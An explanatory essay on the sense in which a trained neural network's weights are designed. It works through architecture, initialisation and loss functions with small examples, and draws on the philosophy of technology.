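# In what sense are a trained neural network's weights designed? Architecture, loss functions, backpropagation and what training finds

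## Weights, training and three meanings of "designed"

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights. People write the program, gather the examples it will learn from and decide what counts as a good answer. An automatic procedure, called training, then sets the weights. People disagree about whether this means the finished network was designed. In October 2023, the American television programme *60 Minutes* interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, a British computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and has since won a Nobel Prize. The reporter Scott Pelley asked how nobody could know exactly how such a system works when it was designed by people (CBS News, *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of advanced AI*, 2023). "No, it wasn't," Hinton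 replied. He said people had designed the learning algorithm, which is "a bit like designing the principle of evolution". When the algorithm interacts with data, he said, it produces complicated networks that are good at doing things, but nobody really understands how they do them.

Hinton's reply combines two claims, that people did not design the network and that people do not understand it. Either can be true without the other. Brewers made beer on purpose for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was, and astronomers understand the orbit of Mars, which nobody designed. It is also unclear what "it" refers to in the exchange. Pelley may have meant the chatbot's behavior, while Hinton was clearly thinking of what happens inside. Sorting this out requires knowing what a network consists of.

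### Units, weights and layers

The basic part of a neural network is the unit, which takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. The bias is another adjustable number, which engineers usually count among the weights. With two inputs x₁ and x₂, weights w₁ and w₂, and bias b, the output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b). If a weight is large and positive, increasing its input raises the total a lot. If the weight is negative, increasing the input lowers the total, and if it is zero, the input has no effect.

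A popular choice for f is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which keeps positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. Units sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. ReLU's kink at zero makes several layers useful, because a chain of weighted sums alone is equivalent to a single weighted sum. The architecture is the fixed plan of which units there are, how they connect and what operations they perform.

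The idea of a weight came from neuroscience. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* recounts, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in 1943 that a nerve cell is a logic device, either on or off. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb pointed out that pathways in the brain grow stronger with use. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 did something similar in a machine, adjusting the weights on its connections according to whether its predictions were right. A weight thus stands in for the strength of a synapse, the junction where one nerve cell acts on another.

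An artificial neuron is a very rough stand-in for a biological one. The historian of science Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine that the McCulloch and Pitts framework is "complete rubbish" as a picture of nervous systems. Maggots have a neuron with 130 inputs and 200 outputs that signals when the body has stretched too far. It fires faster the further the body stretches, so its signal is a matter of degree. An artificial network needs five to eight layers of units to match the complexity of a single biological neuron. Brains also release slow-acting chemicals that change how whole regions respond, and ordinary artificial networks have no counterpart to these. The connections in an artificial network are numbers in a calculation, not physical links, so when Hinton told Pelley that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the brain 100 trillion, he was counting quite different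 kinds of things.

### A training run in five steps

An engineer first chooses an architecture. The smallest possible one is a single unit with one weight w, no bias and no ReLU, so its output is w times the input. The engineer next chooses a loss function, a formula that scores how far the outputs are from what the engineer wants, with lower scores for better outputs. A common one is the square of the error. The engineer then gathers data, which for this small network can be a single example with input 2 and correct output 6.

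The weight needs an initial value, usually a random one. Say it is 1. The network then outputs 2, which misses the target by 4, so the loss is 16. In the fourth step the computer works out the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change if each weight moved a little. Here the gradient is −16, meaning that a small increase in w lowers the loss by about sixteen times that increase. (For networks with many layers, engineers use a procedure called backpropagation to get all the gradients at once.) In the fifth step the optimiser, a rule for turning gradients into changes, updates the weight. A simple optimiser might subtract a tenth of the gradient, which moves w from 1 to 2.6 and reduces the loss from 16 to 0.64. The computer then repeats the last two steps, w moves to 2.92, and after a few more rounds it is very close to 3.

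Training found the value 3, and anyone can see why it is right, since 6 divided by 2 is 3. So people can fully understand a weight that nobody chose, which is one more reason to keep Hinton's two claims separate.

In a training run of any size, people choose the architecture, the loss, the data and the optimiser, and the computer repeatedly adjusts every weight in the network. In larger runs, people can no longer check the answer by division.

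### A network that a person can write by hand

Training is not the only way to get a working set of weights. The logical function XOR ("exclusive or") takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should give 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network with two ReLU units computes it:

output = ReLU(a + b) − 2 × ReLU(a + b − 1)

| a | b | ReLU(a + b) | ReLU(a + b − 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
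| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network has nine adjustable numbers, including biases, and there is a reason for the value of each. The left-hand unit counts how many inputs are on, so both its weights are 1 and its bias is 0. The right-hand unit counts how many inputs are on beyond the first, so its bias is −1. When both inputs are on, the count is 2 and the excess is 1. The output must be 0 in this case, so the excess needs a weight of −2.

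Other weights would also compute XOR. If one triples the input weights of the left-hand unit and divides its output weight by three, the network's outputs stay the same, and it still uses the same method of counting and correcting for the excess. The formula ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) also computes XOR, but by a different method. It measures how far apart the two inputs are, without counting.

The two methods give the same outputs for the four inputs in the table but can differ on others. When a and b are both a half, the counting network outputs 1 and the distance network outputs 0. XOR is defined only for inputs of 0 and 1, so someone who wanted XOR intended neither result. Even a person who picks every weight by hand, for good reasons, therefore produces some behaviour that nobody intended.

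A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, predicts how a text continues. Such models have billions of weights or more. At Hinton's figure of a trillion, a person who set one weight every second without sleeping would need over 31,000 years. Engineers can lay out computer chips with billions of transistors because they know what each block of the chip has to do and have software that repeats the pattern. With XOR, we could reason from the task to the weights. The main obstacle to designing a language model's weights by hand is that nobody has a comparable chain of reasoning from "continue this paragraph sensibly" to the value of any particular weight.

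### Specified, intended, by-product

The XOR networks show three levels at which people might have designed a network: its weight values, its mechanism and its behaviour. The mechanism is the computation that a group of weights carries out, such as counting inputs or measuring the distance between them. The behaviour is the network's output for a given input. Different weight values can implement the same mechanism, and different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour on the inputs anyone cares about.

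The word "designed" is also ambiguous. It can mean that someone *specified* a feature by choosing the exact value, mechanism or behaviour, and can say why. It can mean that someone *intended* a feature and arranged training to get it, without specifying how the network would achieve it. People also stretch the word to cover a *by-product*, a feature that nobody intended but that came out of a procedure people designed.

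In the hand-written counting network, the nine values, the counting and the four outputs in the table are all specified, and the output for two halves is a by-product. If an engineer instead successfully trains a network of the same shape on the four rows of the table, the four outputs are intended. The weights are by-products, and so is whether the network counts or measures distance. The *60 Minutes* broadcast gave another example, football-playing robots at a Google laboratory in London. CBS News said that nobody programmed them to play football; "they were told to score." Scoring is intended, and any footwork that the engineers did not have in mind is a by-product. To a first approximation, a language model looks similar, with broadly intended behaviour produced by mechanisms and values that nobody picked. If so, Pelley and Hinton may both have been right, about different levels.

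These labels describe how a feature came about, and the feature alone doesn't show which label applies. Suppose the engineer freezes the two units of the counting network at their hand-written values and trains only the weights and bias that combine their outputs. Only weights of 1 and −2 with a bias of 0 fit all four rows, and gradient descent will find them. The trained network is then identical to the hand-written one, but if the engineer never worked out the −2, nobody specified it.

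### What philosophers of technology mean by design

The strictest of these meanings is close to what engineers ordinarily do. Kroes (1998), in *Technological Explanations*, describes a design process that starts from the function an artefact should perform and ends with a complete technical description of the whole and of every part. The hand-written XOR network fits this description exactly. A trained network fits it only partly, because training does end with a complete list of parts, the file of weights, but nobody worked out that list from the function.

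That gap matters on the account of artefacts in *The Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts* (Kroes and Meijers, 2002), in which an artefact has both a physical structure and a function. The function is tied to human purposes, which is why an artefact can work well or badly, and the structure has to be adequate to the function. Kroes and Meijers argue that design relates the two. In a training run, people supply the function through the loss and the data, and an automatic search supplies most of the detail of the structure.

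Another school would still call the result designed. In *Produced to Use*, Houkes and Vermaas (2009) describe designing as primarily constructing and communicating a *use plan*, a series of actions by which someone can reach a goal with the help of an object. A use plan for making coffee, for example, includes putting water in the pot and filling the filter. Describing a new object in detail is secondary. By this standard, a company that trains a chatbot, works out what people can do with it and tells them how has done the main part of designing, even if nobody there chose any of the weights.

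The designer must also be able to justify the belief that the object has the capacity the plan relies on. Houkes and Vermaas require this justification to rest on some account, but their definition doesn't specify what kind, so it leaves open whether good test results are enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current survey of the field, *Artifact*, reads them more strictly, as requiring knowledge of what the object's physical capacities contribute causally. On that reading, it is doubtful that a chatbot whose workings nobody understands has a function at all. That seems too strict, because people sold and took aspirin, one of Houkes and Vermaas' own examples, as a painkiller for some seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. If they were justified, it was because they had seen it work. So the use-plan account supports treating "intended" as a real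 sense of "designed" rather than a weaker grade of "specified".

An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Risto Hilpinen's *Artifact* (1999), illustrates by-products with a tailor who makes a coat and leaves scraps of cloth. The scraps result from intentional actions, but the tailor did not intend them. Unlike the scraps, the by-products of training stay in the network. They are more like a car's noise and pollution, which come with the car wherever it goes and which Houkes and Vermaas distinguish from its function of carrying people. Hilpinen also separates the character that a maker intends an object to have from its actual character, which he notes is always much richer. The counting network's answer for two halves is part of its actual character that its makers did not intend.

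It can be unclear whether something is intended or a by-product. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a path that people wear into the ground, without meaning to, by walking between the kitchen and the vegetable garden. Does the path become an artefact when someone notices it and approves, or only when someone starts sweeping off the leaves? The same question arises when a developer discovers an unplanned ability in a network and decides to keep it. It makes sense to answer it separately for each training run. The ability was a by-product of the run that produced it, but if the developer arranges the next run to preserve it, it is intended in the next network.

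### Reasons that nobody had

A by-product can still serve a purpose. The philosopher Dennett, in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), compares two devices for harvesting food from water, the lobster trap and the sieve that a caddis fly larva builds. Both have features that are there for good reasons, and the reasons are very similar. The trap's makers understood most of them and passed them on, but the reasons for the sieve's features "are not represented anywhere", either in the insect's brain or in the process of natural selection. Dennett calls such unrepresented reasons free-floating rationales.

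A mechanism in a trained network can have a rationale of this kind even if no one ever had it in mind. If training on XOR yields a network that counts, there is the same good reason for the −2 as in the hand-written version. This is why the definition of "specified" requires that someone chose the feature and can say why. It is not enough that a reason exists or that someone finds it afterwards, since a biologist who explains the caddis sieve has not designed it. The comparison with evolution is limited, because an engineer chooses the loss function, whereas no one decides what natural selection will favour. A trained network can therefore have intended features, which the caddis sieve lacks.

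The other half of Dennett's contrast, the human maker who knows the reasons in advance, is also open to doubt. Elsewhere, Dennett contrasts Gaudí's basilica in Barcelona, planned from the top down, with a termite castle that no termite planned. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* objects that this only replaces a foresighted divine designer with a foresighted human one. The objection has some force, and Dennett himself allows that trap-makers may have found some features of the lobster trap by blind trial and error. Much ordinary engineering is not fully specified either. A trained network should therefore not have to meet a standard that bridges and lobster traps also fail to meet.

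### Fixing a weight without choosing it

Someone might still argue that people choose the weights indirectly, by choosing the random seed. This is the starting number for the formula a computer uses to make random draws, and the same seed always gives the same draws. In a training run, these draws typically settle the initial weights and the order of the examples. If the code and data stay the same and the hardware repeats every operation exactly, training with a seed of 42 will always produce exactly the same final weights, and training with 43 will produce different ones.

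The engineer has fixed the weights without choosing them. Someone who decides to open a novel at page 42 likewise fixes which word is at the top of the page, but to choose that word, she would have to know what it was and prefer it to another. The engineer doesn't know what any given weight will be, and if one had come out at 0.3 instead of −0.1, she would not have known or cared. The same is true of choices that people make more carefully than the choice of a seed. An engineer may have an excellent reason for picking a certain loss function, and that function may determine much about the network, but her reason for picking it is not a reason for everything that follows from it.

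If she instead trains twenty networks from twenty seeds and keeps the one that makes the fewest mistakes on a test, she does have a reason for preferring it to the other nineteen, and she aimed for its accuracy on that test. But that reason is about the network's behaviour, and she could give it without having looked at a single weight.

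## Choosing the architecture and the starting weights

Someone can pick the best of twenty trained networks without knowing anything about their weights, but choosing an architecture means deciding how many weights there are, which of them must be equal, and which units are not connected. Leaving two units unconnected is the same as fixing the weight between them at zero. These constraints make some functions impossible for the network to compute and others easy for training to find. They don't set the value of any weight that training adjusts.

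### Convolution

Suppose a layer takes a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels and produces a grid of 24 by 24 outputs. In a fully connected layer, every output has its own weight for every pixel, so 784 pixels and 576 outputs require 784 × 576 = 451,584 weights, leaving out the biases. A convolutional layer instead uses a filter, here a grid of 5 by 5 weights. The computer lays the filter over a patch of the image, takes the weighted sum of the pixels there, moves the filter along by one pixel and repeats. The filter fits in 24 positions across and 24 down, so the layer produces 576 outputs with only 25 weights.

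Two decisions reduce the number of weights from 451,584 to 25. The first is locality, which makes each output depend on only a patch of 25 pixels. A layer with locality alone, which the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) calls locally connected, has 576 × 25 = 14,400 weights. The second is weight sharing, which makes all 576 outputs use the same 25 weights. A convolutional layer is therefore a fully connected layer in which an engineer has set 437,184 weights to zero and sorted the other 14,400 into 25 groups of 576 equal weights.

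By the strict definition, the engineer specified those zeros, since she chose the value and can say why. Almost 97% of the weights in this fully connected layer are therefore designed in the fullest sense, but they contribute nothing to its output. The other 25 determine whether the filter responds to vertical edges or to dots, and she left their values to training.

Her reasons are claims about images. Locality makes sense if nearby pixels are more closely related than distant ones, and sharing makes sense if a pattern worth detecting in one part of an image is worth detecting in another. The assumption behind sharing probably holds for holiday photos, but it is less likely to hold for passport photos, where the eyes are always in about the same place.

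Choosing a convolutional architecture also rules out some functions. When an image shifts, the outputs of a convolutional layer shift with it, a property called translation equivariance. *Learning Layer-wise Equivariances Automatically using Gradients* (2023) notes that a layer of weighted sums has this property exactly when its weights depend only on the relative positions of input and output. According to *Equivalence of approximation by convolutional neural networks and fully-connected networks* (2018), purely convolutional networks can approximate only functions with this property. Edge effects aside, no setting of the weights will make such a network report a bright dot in the top half of an image and ignore the same dot in the bottom half. Engineers who need that behavior can add a fully connected layer at the end.

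Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, worked out how much sharing helps in a simplified case where two networks learn to imitate a fixed convolutional network. Both learners use filters of the same size, but one shares a single filter across P positions and the other has a separate filter at each. When the contents of the positions are unrelated, both follow the same learning curve, but the sharing network moves along it exactly P times faster because each example gives the shared filter P corrections and each separate filter only one.

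Neighbouring positions in real images resemble each other, which reduces the advantage of sharing. At a correlation of 0.5 and with equal step sizes, the network with separate filters learned faster. When Mori and Weber tuned the step size for each network, separate filters did better in short training runs and sharing did better in long ones. The test favoured sharing, because the network that supplied the answers was itself convolutional, which made the engineer's claim about the data true by construction.

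### Attention and word order

Language models rely on a different operation, attention, which is the core of the transformer architecture. A transformer represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of, say, 512 numbers. Three grids of weights, the same for every word, turn this list into three new lists called the query, the key and the value. To update a word, the computer compares that word's query with the key of every word in the text by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. It converts these scores into proportions that sum to 1 and uses the proportions to average the values. In "Maria dropped the vase and it broke", a trained network might give "vase" a large proportion when updating "it".

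In a convolution, the strength of each connection is a weight that stays fixed after training. In attention, the network computes the strengths anew for each text, and the weights determine only how. Attention's three grids have 512 × 512 weights each, or 786,432 in total, whether the text has ten words or ten thousand. A fully connected layer for a text of a thousand words would need 512,000 × 512,000 weights, or about 262 billion.

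Engineers who use attention assume that any word may matter to any other, depending on what the two words are. This alone is inadequate for English. Basic attention updates "bit" identically in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", because an average does not depend on the order of the things averaged. So engineers add position encodings, numbers that vary with a word's place in the text, and the matching can then depend on place as well. Some encodings reflect only the distance between two words, which is close to the assumption behind convolution. In models that predict the next word, engineers also stop each word from drawing on later ones by setting the later words' proportions in the average to zero.

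Engineers specify all of this and can give reasons for it. But nobody writes in a rule that a pronoun should match the noun it stands for. The architecture permits a mechanism for matching them, along with a vast number of useless ones.

### Why the weights start out random

Training needs initial values, and setting them all to zero is a bad choice. Suppose someone trains the XOR network from the previous section, with its two ReLU units, and starts all nine numbers at zero. Both units output 0 for every input, so slightly changing their output weights has no effect, and the gradients for those weights are zero. The output weights are also zero, so slightly changing any earlier weight or bias has no effect either. Only the final bias can move. With squared error, it settles at 0.5, the average of the four correct answers, and the network then outputs 0.5 for every input.

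Starting both units at the same non-zero values is not much better. The units give identical outputs and receive identical gradients, so they remain copies throughout training. Together they can compute only what a single ReLU unit could, which does not include XOR.

Mori and Weber found a subtler case of the same problem. If a learner's window is wider than the filter it has to imitate, it can succeed by placing its copy towards the left or right of the window. In their equations, a learner that starts perfectly symmetric stays stuck between these options, and its error never reaches zero. Random initial weights are always slightly asymmetric, and the asymmetry grows exponentially until the learner settles on one placement, which nobody chose. In an ordinary layer, which solution training reaches often doesn't matter, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves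 the network's function unchanged, as *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains.

The random values also need the right size. A unit with n inputs adds up n products of a weight and an input. If the weights are random with an average of zero, the variance of the total is n times the variance of the weights times the average squared input. ReLU then turns negative totals into zero, which removes about half of this on average. Giving the weights a variance of 2/n makes the overall factor n × 2/n × ½ = 1, so signals keep about the same size from layer to layer. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, use this rule and call it Kaiming normal initialisation. For n = 512, the variance is 2/512 and the standard deviation, its square root, is 0.0625.

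Small departures from 0.0625 compound across layers. With a standard deviation of 0.1, each layer would multiply the typical size of the signal by 1.6, making it about 12,000 times too large after twenty layers. With 0.05, the signal would shrink to about a hundredth of its original size over the same twenty layers. Engineers can therefore derive a precise value for the standard deviation, but it specifies only the spread of the initial weights, and the random draw determines each individual weight.

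The draw can leave traces all the same. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that transformers with random weights already favour some outputs systematically, and that the pattern depends on the seed. When its authors compared models before and after training on random sequences, the patterns still correlated weakly. The correlation was reliable enough for them to propose it as a fingerprint for identifying models. Such a fingerprint is a clear by-product, one that goes back to a random draw made before the network saw any data. (How far initial values decide where training ends up is a matter for the section on the optimiser.)

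### What architecture does without learned weights

Drawing a network's weights at random many times produces some functions more often than others. *Deep lifts* (2026) traces the early evidence for this to two papers from 2019 and cites later experiments in which this preference accounts for a significant part of what trained networks favour. However, it also cites results showing that, in some settings, making a network wider helps when gradient descent finds the weights but not when someone draws random weights until they fit the data. So a trained network's leanings come partly from its architecture and partly from the training procedure.

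Between 2017 and 2019, three groups tried to find out how much architecture can do alone. In *Deep Image Prior*, Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017) took a convolutional network with about two million random weights, gave it fixed random noise as input, and trained it to output a single damaged photograph. The network eventually reproduced the damage, but earlier in training it produced a cleaner picture than the one it was learning to copy. In a test on an image with compression artefacts, the result was good after 2,400 steps, but the artefacts had returned by 50,000 steps.

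Ulyanov and colleagues tested the method on nine noisy colour photographs, using a standard measure of closeness to the original (in decibels, higher is better). With two runs averaged, it scored 31.00, while two established methods that also involve no training on other images scored 31.42 and 30.26. When enlarging small pictures fourfold, it scored 29.90, compared with 28.43 for ordinary interpolation and 32.10 for a network trained on a large collection of images.

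Gradient descent adjusts this network's weights thousands of times, so it is misleading to call it untrained, as people sometimes do. But it learns from only one picture, so its preference for clean images has to come from the architecture, the optimiser and the decision to stop early. *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior* (Chakrabarty and Maji, 2019) explains this preference by a real but modest fact about images, that noise is mostly fine detail. The network fits broad, smooth variation first, so stopping early works like a filter that removes the finest detail. The details of the architecture still matter. Adding shortcuts between distant layers, which helps in many recognition tasks, made the network much worse at filling in missing regions.

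Gaier and Ha (2019), in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, went further and removed weight training altogether. They gave every connection in a network the same weight and searched for architectures that worked whatever that weight was. The search began with very sparse networks. It tested each with six shared values between −2 and 2, ranked them by performance and size, and made random changes to the best, such as inserting a unit or adding a connection. One task was to swing a hanging pole upright on a moving cart and balance it. These are the average scores:

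| Weights | Architecture found by Gaier and Ha's search | Ordinary architecture |
|---|---|---|
| A separate random value for each connection | 57 | 21 |
| One random value for all connections | 515 | 7 |
| The best single value for all connections | 723 | 8 |
| All weights trained separately | 932 | 918 |

The architecture found by the search can perform much of the task even when every connection has the same arbitrary weight. The same method gave about 92% accuracy on a standard set of handwritten digits, where guessing would give about 10%. But the first row shows that performance depends heavily on the weights being equal. Gaier and Ha explain that the size of the shared weight matters little, but its consistency across connections matters a great deal, especially in sign. If connections get random signs, an input that should push the cart left may push it right.

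Ramanujan and colleagues took the opposite approach. They left a large network's random weights unchanged and searched inside it for a smaller network that performed well. They gave every connection a score, used only the highest-scoring connections in each layer, and adjusted the scores by gradient descent. Inside a randomly weighted image network, they found a subnetwork that was smaller than a trained ResNet-34, a well-known image network, and matched its accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

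They argue that any given part is very unlikely to have suitable weights, but that the number of possible parts grows so fast with the size of the network that some part almost certainly will. Finding that part is still a form of learning. Choosing which half of a million connections to keep takes nearly a million yes-or-no decisions. Gradient descent, rather than a person, made these decisions using labelled examples, so the selection of these random weights was not itself random.

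### Locality that nobody built in

Training can produce some of the structure that would otherwise be built into the architecture. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), cited by Mori and Weber, found that localised filters can emerge in fully connected networks when the inputs have the right statistics. Every unit in such a network has a connection to every pixel, and training shrinks most of these connections to almost nothing.

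In an intermediate case, *Weight-Sharing Regularization* (2023) trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits with a penalty that encourages weights to take equal values, without fixing in advance which weights should be equal. The networks learned filters like those of a convolutional network, with similar patterns at different positions.

The same mechanism can thus arise in three ways. In a convolutional network, an engineer specifies the sharing. With the penalty, she intends the sharing but leaves its arrangement to training. The local filters that Ingrosso and Goldt found are by-products of training. Someone who saw only the finished weights might not be able to tell how the mechanism arose.

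### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued from seventy years of AI research that engineers mostly shouldn't build such structure in. In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, he wrote, researchers put their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped at first, but then progress levelled off, and general methods that could use more computation overtook these programs. He advised building in methods for discovering things and leaving out what people have already discovered, including their ideas about space and symmetry.

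Convolution is an awkward case for Sutton, because it is an idea about space and symmetry. He mentions it as one of the few notions that modern vision systems still use. His historical argument supports building in less than earlier researchers did, but it doesn't show that researchers should build in nothing.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week, in *A Better Lesson*, that people now put their ingenuity into designing the architecture, collecting the training set and deciding what its labels should teach. He added that making a network learn for itself that objects can appear anywhere in a picture would require many orders of magnitude more computation. Mori and Weber's results make that figure look doubtful as a general rule, since the advantage of sharing weights depends on the data and the length of training. But his main point still holds, because a person who replaces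 a hand-written edge detector with a labelled data set still intends the result, even though she no longer specifies the mechanism.

More recently, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) studied what happens at larger scale in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*. They trained networks to predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces with it. The advantage of building this symmetry into a network grew with computation, as error fell faster in the architectures that handled rotation in more detail. On Sutton's view, the advantage should have mattered less and less. Adding a penalty for breaking the symmetry did not seem to bring the same benefit, so here it mattered whether engineers specified the property or only trained for it.

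This is good evidence against a blanket rule, but the largest models had to fit on a single graphics processor, and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh excluded plain transformers, the obvious choice to represent Sutton's side, as too unstable on this task. They also cite a 2025 study by Brehmer and colleagues in which networks without built-in symmetry did equally well, given rotated training examples and enough computation. Rotation is also an exact symmetry of physics, and nobody has an equally exact law for what makes a paragraph sensible. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) argues that most of this debate has relied on assertion and isolated demonstrations, which seems fair.

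*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts Sutton's lesson but distinguishes knowing about a domain from specialising in it. Engineers may need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, while the system still benefits from working only on proteins. The engineers would then specify less of the mechanism but intend the behaviour just as much.

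### When a machine chooses the architecture

Sutton's advice also applies to architectures, and engineers have partly followed it. In neural architecture search, a program proposes architectures, trains and tests them, and uses the results to propose better ones. *Deep Randomized Neural Networks* (2020) notes that a single search requires training many models. Gaier and Ha avoided this by not training weights, but their aim was different. They say that ordinary searches look for architectures that train well, and that nobody expects those to work before training.

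People still decide what the program may choose from. Gaier and Ha note that the most successful searches combined existing parts such as convolutions and attention, and that with these parts even random search could match the best results of the time. Much of the credit for those architectures therefore belongs to the people who designed the parts. The person running the search wants an accurate network and specifies the options and the test, but may not know why the winning arrangement performed best.

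Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to a very small piece of a language model in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*. They replaced the fixed function inside each unit, the counterpart of ReLU, with an adjustable curve described by 64 numbers, and added a second such curve to the attention layers. They first trained the curves together with the weights of several models. Then they discarded those weights, froze the curves' 128 numbers, and trained new models from scratch.

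The curves improved results on all seven data sets, which covered ordinary English, computer code and school mathematics. They were often specific to their subject, and most curves tuned on mathematics did worse than the standard functions on language and code. Curves that Teney and colleagues tuned on text with scrambled words worked very poorly, so the useful ones must reflect something about structure as well as word frequencies. The new models also contained more useful circuits before training began, which is similar to what Ramanujan and colleagues had found in random networks. All the models were small, with 40 to 120 million weights, and whether the gains persist in large ones is unknown.

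The 128 numbers are weights in the first stage, because training adjusts them, but in the second they are part of the architecture and constrain every model that follows. A person decided to carry them over because they had worked, though she could not say why the seventeenth number has the value it does. So even a fixed part of an architecture can contain values that nobody specified.

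## Choosing the loss function

An architecture does not set the values of the learned weights. Training finds them using a loss function, which, for a given dataset, assigns a number to every possible setting of the weights and so ranks the settings from best to worst.

For the one-weight network from the first section, with input 2 and correct output 6, the loss is (6 − 2w)². A weight of 3 has the lowest loss, and weights of 1 and 5 tie. This ranking depends on the data as much as on the formula. If the engineer adds a second example, with input 1 and correct output 5, no weight fits both examples, and 3.4 has the lowest loss. In large networks, a great many weight settings tie, and the optimiser affects which of them training reaches.

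### Squared error and cross-entropy

Engineers can use any formula as a loss, but the two most common ones follow from maximum likelihood, the principle of choosing the weights that make the observed data most probable. To apply it, the engineer has to assume something about how the data vary.

Suppose the designer assumes that each correct answer y is the network's output f plus random noise from a bell curve of fixed width σ. The probability density of y is then proportional to exp(−(y − f)²/2σ²). If the examples are independent, the density of the whole data set is the product of these densities. Maximising a product is the same as minimising the sum of the negative logarithms of its factors, and here each negative logarithm is (y − f)²/2σ² plus a constant. Since σ is fixed, the weights that maximise the density of the data are those with the smallest sum of squared errors.

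When the answer is one of several categories, the network outputs a probability for each. The probability of the data is then the product of the probabilities p that the network gave to the correct categories. Taking the negative logarithm again turns this product into the sum of −log p, which is the cross-entropy loss.

A different assumption about the noise gives a different loss. If large errors are more common than under a bell curve, the engineer might use a density proportional to exp(−|y − f|/b), and the same steps lead to absolute error, |y − f|. Suppose a bus is 0, 0 and 10 minutes late on three days, and a network with no information about the days has to predict the same lateness, c, for each. The total squared error is 2c² + (10 − c)². Its slope, 4c − 2(10 − c), is zero at c = 10/3, the mean. For c between 0 and 10, the total absolute error is 2c + (10 − c) = 10 + c, which is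 smallest at c = 0, the median.

| Prediction | Total squared error | Total absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 3.33 | 66.7 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 200 | 20 |

The data don't show which prediction is better. Predicting 0 is right on two days out of three, while 3.33 is never right but gives the correct total delay over the three days, which a bus company may care about more. If the network had an input for snow, and it snowed only on the late day, the network could output 10 for snow and 0 otherwise, and both losses would be zero. The choice between losses matters most when a network can't fit its data exactly.

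### Predicting the next token

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. At each position, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1, 0.693 when it is 0.5, 1.386 when it is 0.25, and 4.605 when it is 0.01. It is infinite when the probability is 0.

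This loss favours networks that reproduce the frequencies in the text. Suppose a phrase continues one way 70% of the time and another way 30% of the time. A network that outputs these proportions has an average loss of 0.61, while one that puts 99% on the more common continuation has an average loss of 1.39. The loss favours true statements only indirectly, because people write true sentences more often than any particular false one. If 30% of the texts that named Australia's capital gave it as Sydney, the network with the lowest loss would give Sydney a probability of 30%.

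### Small weights and high rewards

Engineers often add a term to the loss that doesn't depend on the data. Weight decay, in its basic form, adds λ times the sum of the squared weights, where λ is a number the engineer picks. This favors small weights. For the one-weight network with its original example, the loss becomes (6 − 2w)² + λw², which is smallest at w = 12/(4 + λ). With λ = 1, the best weight is 2.4, and the network outputs 4.8 when the correct answer is 6. Engineers accept a worse fit to the training data hoping for a better fit to new data, since large weights often mean that a network has fitted noise.

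Training with cross-entropy requires a correct answer for each example. Sometimes nobody has one, but a person or program can score the answers the network produces. (The section on data and feedback covers where these scores come from and how they can go wrong.) The engineer then treats the score as a reward and looks for the weights with the highest *expected* reward, which is the average reward over the network's answers. A reward such as "the code passed its tests" has no slope for gradient descent to follow. But the gradient of the expected reward equals the average of the reward times the gradient of log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the network gives to answer y. In the policy-gradient method, the computer therefore samples answers, scores them and adjusts the weights to make the high-scoring ones more probable.

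In practice, engineers compare each reward with an average, and the loss for an answer becomes −A × log p(y), where the advantage A measures how far the answer's reward is above or below that average. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version called GRPO, which samples several answers to the same question, then computes A by subtracting the group's average reward from each answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers is right, its advantage is 1.73 and each wrong answer's is −0.58. If all four get the same reward, every advantage is zero. The full objective also limits the size of each update and penalises drift from an earlier copy of the model.

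The formula resembles cross-entropy but has a different optimum. If the more common of the two continuations above gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0, the best network gives the more common one a probability of 100%, not the 70% that would be best under cross-entropy.

### What the loss leaves out

The counting network and the distance network from the first section both have a squared error of zero on the four rows of XOR. The loss depends only on a network's outputs, so two mechanisms that produce the same outputs on the training data have the same loss.

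Weight decay is a partial exception, because it depends on the weights directly. The squared weights and biases of the counting network add up to 10 and those of the distance network to 6, so even a small amount of weight decay gives the distance network the lower loss. But the term measures only the size of the weights, regardless of what they compute. An engineer who added it to avoid fitting noise would favour one method of computing XOR over another, probably without noticing.

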